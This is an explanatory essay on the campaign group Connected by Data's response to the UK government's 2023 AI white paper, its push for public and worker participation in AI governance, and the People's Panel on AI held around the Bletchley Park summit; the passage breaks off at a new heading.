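# Connected by Data's response to the UK's 2023 AI white paper

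## What did the UK government propose in 2023, and who is Connected by Data?

In March 2023, the UK government published a white paper on regulating artificial intelligence (AI). A white paper describes a government policy, often inviting comments, before any law is made. This one proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, give them five principles to apply, and delay legislation. Connected by Data, a small British campaign group that wants communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI, responded to the consultation that June. It objected, among other things, that the government had acknowledged the public's voice without explaining how anyone would listen to it or act on it.

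### The white paper

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March. It built on a July 2022 policy paper, which had drawn comments from more than 130 organisations and individuals. The government saw the patchwork of existing rules as a problem. No single law covered AI, so a firm that used it to set insurance prices might have to comply with data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law. Businesses complained that this was confusing and that small firms were least able to cope with it. Some risks also fell into gaps between regulators. The government had a commercial reason to want some rules as well, because people who distrust AI are reluctant to use it.

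The government chose to regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. It described AI by two features, adaptivity (a system learns patterns from data that people may not be able to see) and autonomy (it can make decisions without a person's continuing control), and left regulators to refine that description for their own fields. A chatbot that handles queries for a clothes shop would not face the same treatment as a similar one in medical diagnosis. Five principles would apply everywhere:

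- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably throughout their lives, and the organisations behind them should keep checking for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that depends on the risk, how the system reaches its results.
- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
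- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

The government qualified the last of these by adding that its approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage". People harmed by an AI system would have the same remedies as before, with better guidance on where to find them.

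The government wanted the principles to be applied by existing sector regulators, which each oversee one industry or area of law, such as the Financial Conduct Authority or the medicines regulator. At first, regulators would have no legal duty to apply them. They would use their existing powers and resources, and the government did not expect to widen any regulator's remit. Later, "when parliamentary time allows", ministers expected to introduce a duty to have due regard to the principles. This fairly light duty would require a regulator to show that it had taken each principle into account, but the regulator could still decide that its sector needed no action. If monitoring suggested that the voluntary system was working, the government would not introduce the duty.

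The UK Government justified this restraint by arguing that sector regulators knew their industries and that a new AI regulator would interfere with their work. It also said early legislation might burden businesses and become unsuitable as the technology changed. Sir Patrick Vallance, who reviewed regulation for the government, had warned against rushing. Ministers also wanted regulators to consider the drawbacks of not using AI, for example in hospitals or heavy industry, as well as the risks of using it.

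The government partly conceded a weakness in its framework, which relied on regulators it knew were unevenly prepared. Its own research had found possible gaps in many regulators' technical expertise, knowledge of the market and capacity to build relationships with groups they did not normally deal with. Some regulators had also said they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles at all. The government offered regulators coordination and perhaps a shared pool of experts.

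The coordination was to come from what the government called central functions. Officials would:

- monitor and evaluate the framework as a whole;
- help regulators to apply the principles consistently;
- keep a register of AI risks across the economy;
- support innovators, partly through a "sandbox" in which regulators help firms to bring new products to market;
- educate businesses and the public;
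- scan for new developments;
- keep UK rules compatible with those of other countries.

All of this would start inside government at first, though ministers left open moving it to an independent body later. The risk function would also cover remote dangers, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence. The government thought it was too early for specific regulation of foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that developers train on vast amounts of data and adapt to many tasks. However, it raised the possibility of requiring developers to report models above a certain size.

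### What it promised the public

The white paper mentions the public and civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as charities, campaign groups and trade unions) several times. In the best-known passage, a list of the framework's qualities, the UK Government wrote that a "collaborative" framework would encourage government, regulators and industry to work together and "ensure that the voice of the public is heard and considered". This wording does not include the public among the parties working together. Elsewhere, the government undertook to bring trade unions, advocacy groups and the general public together with industry and academics through the central functions. It wanted its evaluation to draw on "seldom heard voices" and promised to educate people so that they could take part in revising the framework. It had already used research on public expectations when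 it revised the five principles.

The white paper mentioned the public but provided no mechanism for involving them. It proposed no body with public members, no duty on regulators to consult the people AI affects, and no requirement that anyone reply to what those people said. It listed the best way to gather input from "across industry and consumers" among the things the government still had to work out.

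The government described four possible models for the sandbox, said which it preferred for a pilot, and asked four consultation questions about them. It offered nothing comparable for public participation, in the sense of involving people in making a decision and not only informing or polling them. A white paper is an early document, and more detail was due in a promised "roadmap", but the sandbox proposals show that the government could already be specific where it wanted to be.

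The consultation also did not ask how the public should take part in governing AI. It opened with the white paper and ran for twelve weeks, until 21 June 2023, mainly through an online survey. The government asked 22 numbered questions, plus ten more on legal responsibility, foundation models and sandboxes. Two dealt with redress, and one asked what would help individuals and consumers to use AI confidently. Respondents who cared about public participation had to raise it under an open question, such as the last of the 22, which invited people to point out flaws and gaps. On 4 July, after the consultation had closed, the government corrected the first question in its printed list, which should have asked whether telling people about AI use would "improve" transparency, not "adequately ensure" it.

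Anyone could respond to the consultation. The consultation page, the UK Government's *AI regulation* (2023), records 409 responses from large companies, regulators, universities, charities, private individuals and others. Officials also engaged with 364 people through roundtables, workshops and meetings, and some of the roundtables dealt with marginalised communities and citizens' perspectives. People outside industry therefore had a say during the consultation, but the white paper left open what say they would have afterwards.

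### Connected by Data

Jeni Tennison founded Connected by Data in March 2022. She has a doctorate in AI and led the development of legislation.gov.uk, the official website for UK statutes. According to Creative Commons' biography *Jeni Tennison*, she joined the Open Data Institute as technical director in 2012, became its chief executive in 2016 and became its vice president in 2020. The institute works with companies and governments on trustworthy uses of data. Tennison left it at the end of 2021. In Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2022-23*, she explained that many academics and think tanks argued for public participation in decisions about data, but nobody was campaigning for it.

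Connected by Data's first funding came from the Shuttleworth Foundation, which gave Tennison one of its final fellowships. The fellowship paid for her time and had provided the organisation with $275,000 by February 2024, according to Connected by Data's *About us*. In November 2022 Tennison announced in *Weeknotes* (2022) £100,000 from the Mohn Westlake Foundation and £45,500 from the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, the latter shared with the policy specialist Gavin Freeguard. The Reform Trust grant was for work on a data protection bill then before Parliament and on the parties' manifestos. Income for the first year was £325,000. Connected by Data told MPs in evidence in November 2022 that it had three staff, and by May 2023 it had seven.

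Tennison also set the group up to last three to five years at most, as she recalled in *Why we're winding up in 2027* (2026). According to the board minutes in Macaulay's *Governance Board* (2025), she chose this limit because she expected the context to change within five years, and because she thought that by then an organisation's energy can shift from having an effect to keeping itself going.

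Connected by Data campaigns for collective data governance, which means making decisions about data through groups and communities, not only through individual consent and rights. Tennison (2023), in *Data Protection and Digital Information (No.2) Bill*, gave Parliament an everyday example to support the case for it. An electricity company collects detailed consumption data from customers who have smart devices at home, and uses it to automatically change the times of day at which it offers cheaper electricity to everyone.

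A customer who has no smart devices and has never agreed to share anything keeps her own data private, but other customers' data can still affect her tariff. Those customers were asked only about themselves, although their data shaped the terms for the whole customer base, so nobody's consent covered the decision about her tariff. Data protection law mostly gives rights to "data subjects", the people whom the data describes. Tennison also wanted rights for "decision subjects", the people significantly affected by an automated decision, whether or not the system used data about them.

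One fair objection is that prices have always depended on what other customers do, and nobody thinks this entitles every shopper to a vote. The group's proposal partly addresses this by covering only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, though people could still disagree a good deal about what counts as significant.

Tennison had two further objections to relying on consent. The first was that people are badly placed to judge what they are agreeing to. In *We need a more collective approach to data governance*, Tennison (2022) wrote that when she set up an email account, she could not tell, despite her expertise, what Google's optional "smart features" would mean for her or the people she wrote to. The second was that many small choices together affect elections, competition between companies and the environment in ways that no individual can weigh. She compared this with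 food, which shoppers can choose without testing it for poison because laws and inspectors have already ruled out the worst.

Tennison listed several alternatives to these individual choices: laws passed by parliaments, ethics boards that control access to health data, citizens' juries, and new institutions such as data trusts and cooperatives. She admitted that none suits every case and that many small organisations cannot afford a jury. The larger difficulty was that a company can convene a jury and then ignore it. Tennison therefore gave Connected by Data three jobs when she launched it in *Why this?*: to change how people talk about data, to develop practical methods of collective decision-making, and to win legal obligations for organisations to act on the results.

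The white paper's insurance example shows how far apart the government and Connected by Data were. The government was concerned that an honest firm using AI to set prices could not easily tell which rules applied to it. Four months earlier, in evidence to MPs, Connected by Data had used insurance to illustrate a problem for customers. A person who gets one quote cannot see racial bias in it, because the bias shows up only when someone compares many people's quotes. A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot tell that anything is wrong. The group therefore wanted companies to publish data on the overall effects of their systems, and civil society organisations to be able to complain on a community's behalf.

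However, Connected by Data agreed with the government on the basic structure. In the same evidence, the group recommended relying on existing regulators wherever possible, with Ofgem, for instance, overseeing AI in the energy sector. It disagreed with the government about how much power those regulators should have and who should have a right to be heard.

### The spring of 2023

While the consultation was open, the government turned its attention to the most powerful models and the companies that made them. It had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to build up British capability, and it chose Ian Hogarth as chair, who in April had called for slowing down "the race to God-like AI". Downing Street and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held roundtables with industry. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* complained in late June that civil society and the public were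 notably absent from them. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, told London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early access to their models for safety research, and the government announced an international AI summit for the autumn. Connected by Data hoped the summit would have a wider guest list than the roundtables. It saw one encouraging sign in the online form Hogarth had put up for anyone who wanted to get in touch.

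## What did the response ask for, and how would it work?

Connected by Data made six main points in its response, which amount to a complaint that the government's plan was too narrow and gave too little power to regulators, civil society and the public. Only this summary of the response appears to be public, and it covers the white paper's faults more than how to correct them. The best guides to the group's remedies are the evidence it gave MPs in November 2022, seven months before the response, and some proposals it helped to draft in Tallinn in September 2023, after the consultation had closed.

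### The six points

Connected by Data's response began by arguing that AI brings large opportunities and threats, including for economic growth and democracy, and that an "overfocus on remote and extreme risks" should not hide nearer harms and benefits. The white paper was an odd target for this complaint because it mentioned existential risk only briefly, as a "high impact but low probability" matter for the central risk function, and its case studies covered topics such as recruitment, insurance and self-driving vehicles. The complaint better fits the months that followed. In its June newsletter, Connected by Data objected that media alarm about existential risk was displacing thought about harms AI could already cause. The group did not deny that extreme risks exist, but it offered no way of deciding how much attention they deserve.

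The response's main remedy was co-design, in which people with many perspectives, disciplines and interests would help set the rules and stay involved when regulators and companies put them into practice. According to the response, the public can get the benefits of AI "only" in this way. That claim is too strong, because the white paper listed benefits, such as DeepMind's predictions of protein structures and the detection of bank fraud, that arrived without co-designed regulation. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that people who live with a system may notice problems its designers and regulators miss.

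Connected by Data was right that the white paper gave no method for hearing the public. The group added that nothing explained how regulators, or the companies that build and use AI, would have the findings "enforced". Enforcing findings goes well beyond hearing the public, and the group did not specify which findings should be enforced.

The response also argued that sector regulators, the "backbone" of the plan, would have too little legal power, money and skill to carry it out. Others agreed. In *AI Regulation Proposals*, a response from a university research hub, Joshua Krook reported that regulators at a workshop on 22 May 2023 said they were short of technical AI experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which the white paper expected to help write guidance on AI in recruitment and insurance, called the safeguards "inadequate", as Connected by Data noted in July. The foundation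 Carnegie UK (2023) objected to the "wait and see" approach of leaving each regulator to deal with risks as they appeared and trying to make the results consistent afterwards.

The government planned for its central functions to identify powers and skills that regulators lacked, and ministers could then fill the gaps. Connected by Data wanted regulators to have enough power and money from the start. People may be harmed while ministers wait, although ministers who act early may grant the wrong powers. Under the white paper, civil society groups such as charities and unions would mainly supply evidence and advice. Connected by Data saw them as "drivers of accountability" who should also scrutinise the systems that public bodies use themselves.

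The group concluded that these omissions made the plan "unbalanced, narrow and technocratic", and that political and technological developments had already outpaced it. Its head of campaigns and policy, Adam Cantwell-Corn, had used similar words in *Ada Lovelace Institute roundtable on the AI White Paper*, after a discussion in May at the institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. He worried that a "narrow and technocratic logic of innovation" could confine civil society to "shaving off the sharp edges".

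Ministers could fairly reply that they kept the rules flexible because change was rapid. The journal article *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), published during the consultation, also argued that a sector-led approach could produce rules that suit their context, though it expressed reservations about central government's growing emphasis on innovation. The charge of narrowness is harder to answer, because making rules flexible doesn't settle who gets to revise them.

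Finally, the response called for a renewed approach that would direct AI towards "the most pressing socio-economic issues" and give communities a powerful voice. This is its least developed point, as the summary names neither the issues nor the communities and does not mention workers. Tim Davies, the group's research and practice director, gave a better idea of what such an approach might involve in *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, which concerned principles for developers of advanced AI. He wanted AI resources and skills to go to institutions already working on problems such as sustainable development. Otherwise, he warned, companies might treat good works in one place as "ethical offsets" for harm elsewhere.

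### How anyone would notice a biased price

People can challenge a harmful system only if somebody notices the harm. In its 2022 evidence, Connected by Data argued that data protection law made this unlikely. The rules on automated decisions covered only systems that used personal data, so a system that relied on satellite images or sensor readings could fall outside them. Complaints had to come from the people whom the data described. The UK had also declined to adopt Article 80(2) of the GDPR, the European data protection law, which would have let organisations complain without instructions from any of those people.

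Connected by Data's insurance example shows why individual complaints are not enough. Suppose an insurer quotes car insurance prices to 1,000 drivers, half from ethnic group A and half from ethnic group B (all numbers here are invented).

| Drivers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No past claims | 400 drivers, average £500 | 200 drivers, average £550 |
| Past claims | 100 drivers, average £800 | 300 drivers, average £880 |
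| All drivers | 500 drivers, average £560 | 500 drivers, average £748 |

A woman in group B with no past claims gets a quote of £550. Suppose quotes for drivers with clean records typically vary by about £100 either side of the average, because cars and postcodes differ. Many drivers in group A will then pay more than she does, so she can't tell whether her group is charged more by comparing prices with a few friends. But with hundreds of drivers in each group, chance would almost never produce a £50 gap between the averages. Someone with all the quotes can see that group B pays 10% more on average than group A for the same claims record.

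The bottom row of the table is misleading on its own. The overall gap is £188, but £120 of it arises because more drivers in group B have made claims. If the insurer charged group B's drivers group A's prices, they would pay £680 on average, so the unexplained part is £68. The insurer might attribute some of that to postcodes, and campaigners might answer that postcode is a proxy for race. People outside the company would need the published figures to start that argument, though the figures would not settle it.

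The UK Government acknowledged in the white paper that it can be hard to judge whether an algorithm is fair without sensitive personal data about the people it affects. For example, an insurer that does not know its customers' ethnicity cannot compare the algorithm's effects on different ethnic groups. Connected by Data wanted organisations to explain how they measured effects on equality, but its evidence did not address how they would get the data.

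The group proposed requiring organisations, particularly those with new or high-risk systems, to publish their assessments of risk, ethics and impact. Each assessment would have to describe how the organisation carried it out, so that readers could check whether the organisation had consulted the people affected and dealt with their concerns. Organisations would also publish information on how well a system worked and what effects it had in use. Only auditors and regulators would see the underlying code and datasets.

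A charity could then compare the insurer's figures and complain on behalf of everyone in group B. The regulator would have deeper access and could investigate why the prices differed. Connected by Data called for regulators and tribunals to resolve such complaints, and for meaningful penalties.

British law already had a similar device, the super-complaint, which lets designated organisations complain to a regulator about harm to a whole group. Participants at the Ada Lovelace roundtable mentioned it as a possible model, since lawsuits on behalf of large groups face legal barriers. They spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets people report what they heard but not who said it. Cantwell-Corn recorded their ideas without adopting them as Connected by Data's policy.

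The same participants wanted civil society to have more power, but saw a danger in relying on charities to find and fix harms instead of the state or the companies that use AI. In the insurance case, a charity would need time to pursue the complaint and someone who could analyse the figures, and a community without such a charity might get no help. In its evidence, Connected by Data asked for publication to be accompanied by support for affected groups, but did not say who would fund it.

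The roundtable also discussed an AI ombudsman to investigate complaints. Participants said that existing ombudsman schemes and the justice system were already performing badly, and that a separate regime for AI might cut complaints off from established redress. A biased insurance price harms the customer in the same way whether a person or an algorithm set it.

### A right to take part earlier

Connected by Data also wanted affected people and communities to have a right to participate in developing and governing AI systems, not just to complain after being harmed. In its example of recruitment software, the public would help shape general rules for the whole economy, and each employer would work out its own use of the software with its employees and prospective applicants. The group thought both kinds of participation were necessary because sensible general rules can still result in a bad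 system in a particular workplace.

High-level regulation would require this involvement, along with transparency and routes of appeal. Regulators would then write binding codes of conduct for particular uses, and could revise them faster than Parliament can pass a law. Existing regulators would do most of this work. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, would support them and cover areas where no other regulator had powers. Regulators would have both the power and the duty to review how organisations in their sectors used AI. The white paper had raised only the possibility of a much lighter duty, to have due regard to its principles.

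Connected by Data proposed that an independent overseer, reporting directly to Parliament, should hold government bodies to account. It suggested the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, as one possibility. Within organisations, directors and trustees would be accountable for the effects of AI decisions much as they are for finances.

The evidence did not explain what participation would look like from day to day. For workplaces, roundtable participants cited the works councils of Germany and Austria, where workers' representatives have legal powers and access to expert advice to shape the technology their employers introduce. For regulators and public bodies, the closest thing to a design came from the Tallinn workshop, which Connected by Data held on 4 September 2023 alongside a summit of the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments make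 commitments to openness. *Meeting the digital governance challenge* (Davies, 2023) set out three draft commitments that governments could adopt.

One proposal concerned buying technology. A council, for example, would set up an oversight group of its own IT and data staff, along with workers, civil society organisations and informed citizens. The group would receive information about purchases, ask questions, give advice and publish reports. It could examine a large contract closely at any stage, but the draft gave it no veto. The group would cover all technology, not only products sold as AI, because suppliers often add AI to software that a council already uses.

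Another proposal would have governments write their national data and AI strategies with the public, and set up lasting ways for people to oversee the results. The third was about regulators, so it came closest to the white paper. Government and civil society would map the powers regulators already had, and the public would deliberate on the terms under which AI companies deserved a "social licence", meaning ongoing public acceptance of how they operate. Each regulator would also set up at least one permanent way of hearing from the public, such as a complaints channel, a network of researchers from affected communities, a trained citizens' jury, or audits done jointly with those communities.

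Workshop participants applied the third draft to elections. Mapping might show that existing rules on campaign spending could expose some uses of AI, and deliberation might establish which uses voters considered acceptable. A regulator could also look for improper targeting of small groups by asking the public to send in election adverts they had seen. Davies acknowledged that the drafts needed "a lot more development".

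### Who takes part, who pays, and what binds the regulator?

If "affected" people have a right to participate, someone must decide who is affected. Connected by Data's *GDC submission*, written for the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, used "decision subjects" to cover both a person facing an automated fraud check and communities affected by transport investment. The person facing the check is easy to identify, but a new railway might affect a whole region. A firm's prospective job applicants are not organised as a group and may not yet know that they will apply.

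A group chosen by lottery can resemble the population, but most of its members may know little about the service. An open invitation brings in people with direct experience, but also those with the most time or the strongest opinions. Kristen Robinson of the Open Contracting Partnership, which campaigns for better public procurement, favoured people with a stake. At a later discussion of the Tallinn drafts, reported by Helena Hollis in *Connected Conversation*, Robinson said some of the best practice came from patients' rights organisations and parents' groups. She doubted that a single committee could oversee purchases as varied as a government's, and warned that people tire of participation without a clear goal. She preferred to involve them while a public body was in early discussions with suppliers, and to keep them involved as the system came into use. Connected by Data kept pursuing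 the idea, and in October 2025 it helped to launch *Principles for Public Participation in AI Procurement*.

It also matters who chooses the participants. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, a study of a proposed Canadian law, criticised a government department for trying to both regulate and promote AI, and judged its public consultation insufficient. The UK white paper gave central government a similar dual role. A department that wants AI adopted quickly has a reason to invite people who will not delay it, so it would be better for an independent body to recruit participants. Neither the 2022 evidence nor the Tallinn drafts assigned that task to anyone.

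They also contained no budget. The white paper expected regulators to manage with their existing resources, which Connected by Data had argued were already too small. If a regulator short of AI specialists has to pay for a citizens' jury from the same budget, it may have no staff to act on the jury's advice. Foundations and research institutes supported the People's Panel on AI, which the group ran that November. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24* described such exercises as "(relatively) cheap", but a single panel lasting a few days costs much less than permanent arrangements at every regulator. The call in the 2022 evidence for regulation in proportion to a system's risk and novelty partly met this objection, because employers would not have to consult staff about every minor tool.

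The proposals were least clear about what would bind the regulator. Connected by Data complained in its response that nobody would enforce what the public said, yet the Tallinn draft asked only that the results of deliberation be "shared with, and used by, regulators". A regulator could satisfy that wording by mentioning a report and carrying on as before. Davies (2023), in *Data and AI Governance*, wrote that campaigners had so far done relatively little to develop policies on transparency, public participation and redress. Tonu Basu of the Open Government Partnership said at the later discussion that it was still unsettled whether algorithmic accountability rules should be binding.

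Making the public's recommendations fully binding would also cause problems. Parliament gives a regulator particular duties and powers, and a jury might ask for something outside them. Jurors would be a few dozen people chosen by lottery, whom voters had not elected and could not remove. But voters cannot remove regulators either, and the white paper left many detailed choices to them. One workable compromise would require a regulator to respond publicly to each recommendation and give reasons for any it rejected. The regulator would still make the decision, but would find it harder to ignore the public. Even this would be unusual. Hollis reported findings by Adam Zable, of the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, that 18 of 43 countries with national AI strategies had done some public outreach while writing them, and that few governments had shown how the public's contributions affected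 the result.

### Would participation speed up adoption?

Connected by Data argued that co-design would increase trust and "drive innovation and adoption". This was a shrewd argument to make to a government that wanted more AI and had said in the white paper that trust increases adoption. The claim that participation increases trust is more doubtful. In its 2022 evidence, the group reasoned that taking part improves people's understanding of a technology and makes them more willing to use it, but it cited no study that had measured adoption.

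Some roundtable participants suggested instead that more transparency might reduce trust, at least initially, and called trust a slippery concept that is easy to manipulate. A reduction is plausible in the insurance example, where customers in group B would have good reason to trust the company less after seeing the figures. They might trust it more if it then corrected its prices, but that would depend on the regulator's powers as well as on publishing the data.

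Participation can also lead people to reject a system, and Connected by Data would not have regarded this as a failure. It wrote in its evidence that transparency should help effective systems to spread and "prevent adoption of ineffective ones". Consultation also takes time, and delaying a system that works postpones its benefits. The white paper asked regulators to consider such drawbacks of not using AI. Participation could therefore speed up some projects and stop others, and it could raise or lower adoption overall. To find out which, researchers could compare similar public bodies that introduced the same kind of system with and without public involvement, and record how many people used it, how many complained, and whether it was still running a few years later.

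## How did the group campaign for a public and worker say in AI policy?

On 20 June 2023, the day before the white paper consultation closed, three workers described in Parliament how technology was affecting their jobs: Garfield Hylton of Amazon, Luke Elgar of Royal Mail, and Laurence Bouvard, an actress and voiceover artist. Connected by Data organised the event with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions, and Tennison chaired it with Mary Towers of the TUC. Connected by Data reported a week later that three MPs also spoke: Mick Whitley, a Labour member sponsoring a bill on AI and workers' rights; Steph Peacock, the shadow data minister; and Damian Collins, a former technology minister. Many other parliamentarians attended.

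The group's wish for ministers to hear from workers is clearer from the event than from its response to the white paper. The event gave the three a chance to be heard but no continuing role. Whitley's bill was a private member's bill, which seldom becomes law without government support.

That month the group also signed *Key principles for an alternative AI white paper* (2023), a joint statement by about 30 organisations, lawyers and academics that focused on decisions by public authorities. The Public Law Project, a legal charity that works on how public bodies treat people, organised the statement. It called for Parliament to require public bodies to tell people when an automated system had helped to decide their case, list each system on a public register, and publish assessments of its risks and effects. Officials would have to consider each case properly and not just approve the computer's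 answer. The people a new tool would affect would have a chance to help design it before the government used it. The signatories also wanted a ban on uses that threatened fundamental rights, and a specialist regulator with the power to audit public systems.

The call for a specialist regulator was in tension with Connected by Data's evidence to MPs seven months earlier, which had favoured existing regulators wherever possible. Organisations often sign joint statements without agreeing with every line, so the group's signature is weak evidence that it had changed its mind.

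### The letter to the Prime Minister

The government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. On 30 October, Connected by Data published an open letter to Rishi Sunak with the TUC and the digital rights group Open Rights Group. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it.

The TUC published the full text. The signatories complained that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities whom AI affected most, and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They called it a closed-door event, too concerned with speculation about remote existential risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of present harm were:

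- algorithms that fire people from their jobs;
- lenders that profile applicants unfairly by identity or postcode;
- authoritarian biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing;
- a few large technology companies squeezing out small businesses and artists.

The signatories demanded "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to these harms and for a wide range of experts, both at the summit and in the work that would follow it. With the summit two days away, they could realistically change only the later work, but they did not propose a procedure for it.

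Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* highlighted prominent signatories such as Amnesty International, Mozilla, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and the International Trade Union Confederation, whose member unions represent 191 million workers. However, the confederation signed on its members' behalf, and probably few of those workers had a view about the Bletchley Park summit.

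The UK Government said in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) that misuse of AI, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems needed urgent international discussion. It wanted a "small and focused discussion" among about 100 people. Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, also mentioned the size of the venue, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Sunak had said in a speech on 26 October that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be very serious if it happened. He refused to rush into regulation because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand.

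The government acknowledged the harms in the letter, naming bias, misinformation and mass automation as wider risks, but thought that existing international talks and domestic policy, including the white paper, were the best ways to address them. Before the summit, it had also arranged four events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Members of the public could put questions to Clifford and Donelan online.

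This division of labour made some sense, because a two-day meeting cannot cover everything and biological weapons call for different experts from unfair dismissal. But it left the campaigners relying on the white paper, which they had already criticised for giving the public no dependable role. Online questions did not give anyone a part in the decisions. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*, pointed out that officials had held few if any direct discussions with members of the public before the summit, yet reported in their summary of that engagement that public "scepticism and fears" were holding back adoption.

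The letter was less fair about the summit's subject matter. The chairs' summaries in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) record the view that GPT-4 and similar models already made attacks slightly easier for less skilled people, so misuse was not an entirely remote risk. One of the four roundtables on risk also dealt with threats to democracy, human rights and equality. Its participants concluded that governments should involve a wide cross-section of citizens, for example on advisory boards. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired another roundtable on the role of scientists, where participants also recognised a need to hear from the public. These conclusions came close to what the letter's signatories wanted, though the government published them as summaries of discussion and not as UK policy.

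The UK Government's list of confirmed attendees also included civil society groups, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which had signed the letter. The signatories' phrase "selective and limited" is therefore more accurate than the Open Rights Group's accompanying comment that the government had "excluded" critical experts and activists.

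### An alternative agenda

On 31 October, Connected by Data invited people to design the summit they would have preferred. The 45-minute workshop was part of the AI and Society Forum, where participants set much of the programme. According to Freeguard's *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, the organisers began with 12 challenges from a report by the House of Commons science and technology committee, including bias, privacy, work and existential risk. They added four of their own: the environment, democracy, competition and "people power". Participants thought the list was still about things rather than people, so they added more.

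Each person then voted for one theme. None of the five winners came from the MPs' list. The organisers had suggested two of them, people power and democracy, and participants had proposed the other three, equity, economic growth and regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control over its regulators.

Small groups wrote the headline they wanted from each imaginary summit and discussed the work needed before and after it. The people power group talked about citizens' juries and companies run as cooperatives. The equity group wanted to open up foundation models and make computing power a basic utility. The democracy group proposed a treaty and a "NATO for AI", without the military element. The group worried about regulatory capture wanted the government to publish a human rights framework for AI, and the growth group wanted everyone to share the gains.

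The people who chose to attend this forum were never likely to make existential risk their top priority, and in 45 minutes they had no time to work out who would pay for computing as a utility. At the end, the organisers asked for a five-word lesson for Bletchley Park. Answers ranged from "Resist AI" to "Safety is the bare minimum".

### How the People's Panel worked

The group's most ambitious project that autumn was the People's Panel on AI, which brought members of the public to the AI Fringe. The Fringe, a series of public events held in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November, was separate from the government's summit but meant to complement it. It had a wider range of speakers than the summit, though it was not a civil society event. *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the event's report, lists Google DeepMind and Barclays among the partners, as well as Mozilla and the Ada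 Lovelace Institute.

Connected by Data had the panel members chosen by lottery, a method known as sortition. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, explained that the Sortition Foundation, which specialises in such lotteries, wrote to people on an opt-in list. More than 490 expressed an interest. The foundation drew 12 of them at random, balancing the group by characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity and previous experience of AI. They were aged 22 to 70 and came from towns and rural areas across England. Some had never used an AI tool.

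Hopkins Van Mil announced a panel of 12 in *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), and 11 people took part. The firm ran the discussions so that the campaigners would not lead them. The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder, with support from the Ada Lovelace Institute and two programmes connected with the University of Cambridge. The panel met for two hours on Zoom on 25 October and then spent four days in London.

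The first day, 31 October, was a half-day. Members talked about AI they already knew, such as smart speakers and social media, then went to the British Library to hear speakers including Nick Clegg of Meta. Abeba Birhane, a researcher at Mozilla, helped them make sense of what they had heard afterwards.

On Wednesday, the panel members tried out generative AI and spoke to scientists one to one. Davies (2023) reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* that they were surprised when ChatGPT named Boris Johnson as Prime Minister, which it did because its knowledge stopped in January 2022. At a Fringe session on public involvement, they asked why the discussion started from technology rather than from what is good for society. That evening, they wrote questions that started from society, about where people want to live and how they want to work.

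On Thursday, the panel considered who should do what. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), members watched a recording of the summit's working groups reporting their conclusions and questioned four experts, including an official from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They also wrote a "postcard" from 2028 describing a world in which AI had gone well, with more efficient health services, better protection from harmful content and less time spent in front of screens.

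The panel spent Friday morning agreeing its recommendations and presented them that afternoon to an audience in London and online. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published all seven:

1. A global governing body for AI, bringing together citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the global south included in cooperation on regulation.
2. A UK system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions. Roundtables of scientists, ethicists, civil society, industry and others would provide evidence, and government and citizens would work with them on decisions.
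3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities. These would cover risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training so that nobody is left behind. Employers could contribute to a tax fund for retraining.
5. A continued national conversation on AI, which would include keeping the People's Panel. Members argued that the country already trusts citizens to make grave decisions on juries.
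6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
7. Transparency at all times from everyone involved. One example was a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which would protect intellectual property but let others see the record when something went wrong.

The retraining fund and the flight recorder are specific enough for an official to cost or reject. The second recommendation is the closest to Connected by Data's response to the white paper, but it does not specify whether citizens would make decisions or only advise. Members were firmer about companies, wanting binding rules with penalties. One asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) also lists things members thought AI should not do, such as replace judges and jurors or increase inequality.

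The panel also reviewed the summit and the Fringe, and its verdict differed in part from the open letter. Members wanted to hear more about current harms, climate change and the power of technologists. But they were glad that governments at Bletchley Park had recognised the importance of AI safety, and they asked for practical systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

### The panel as evidence

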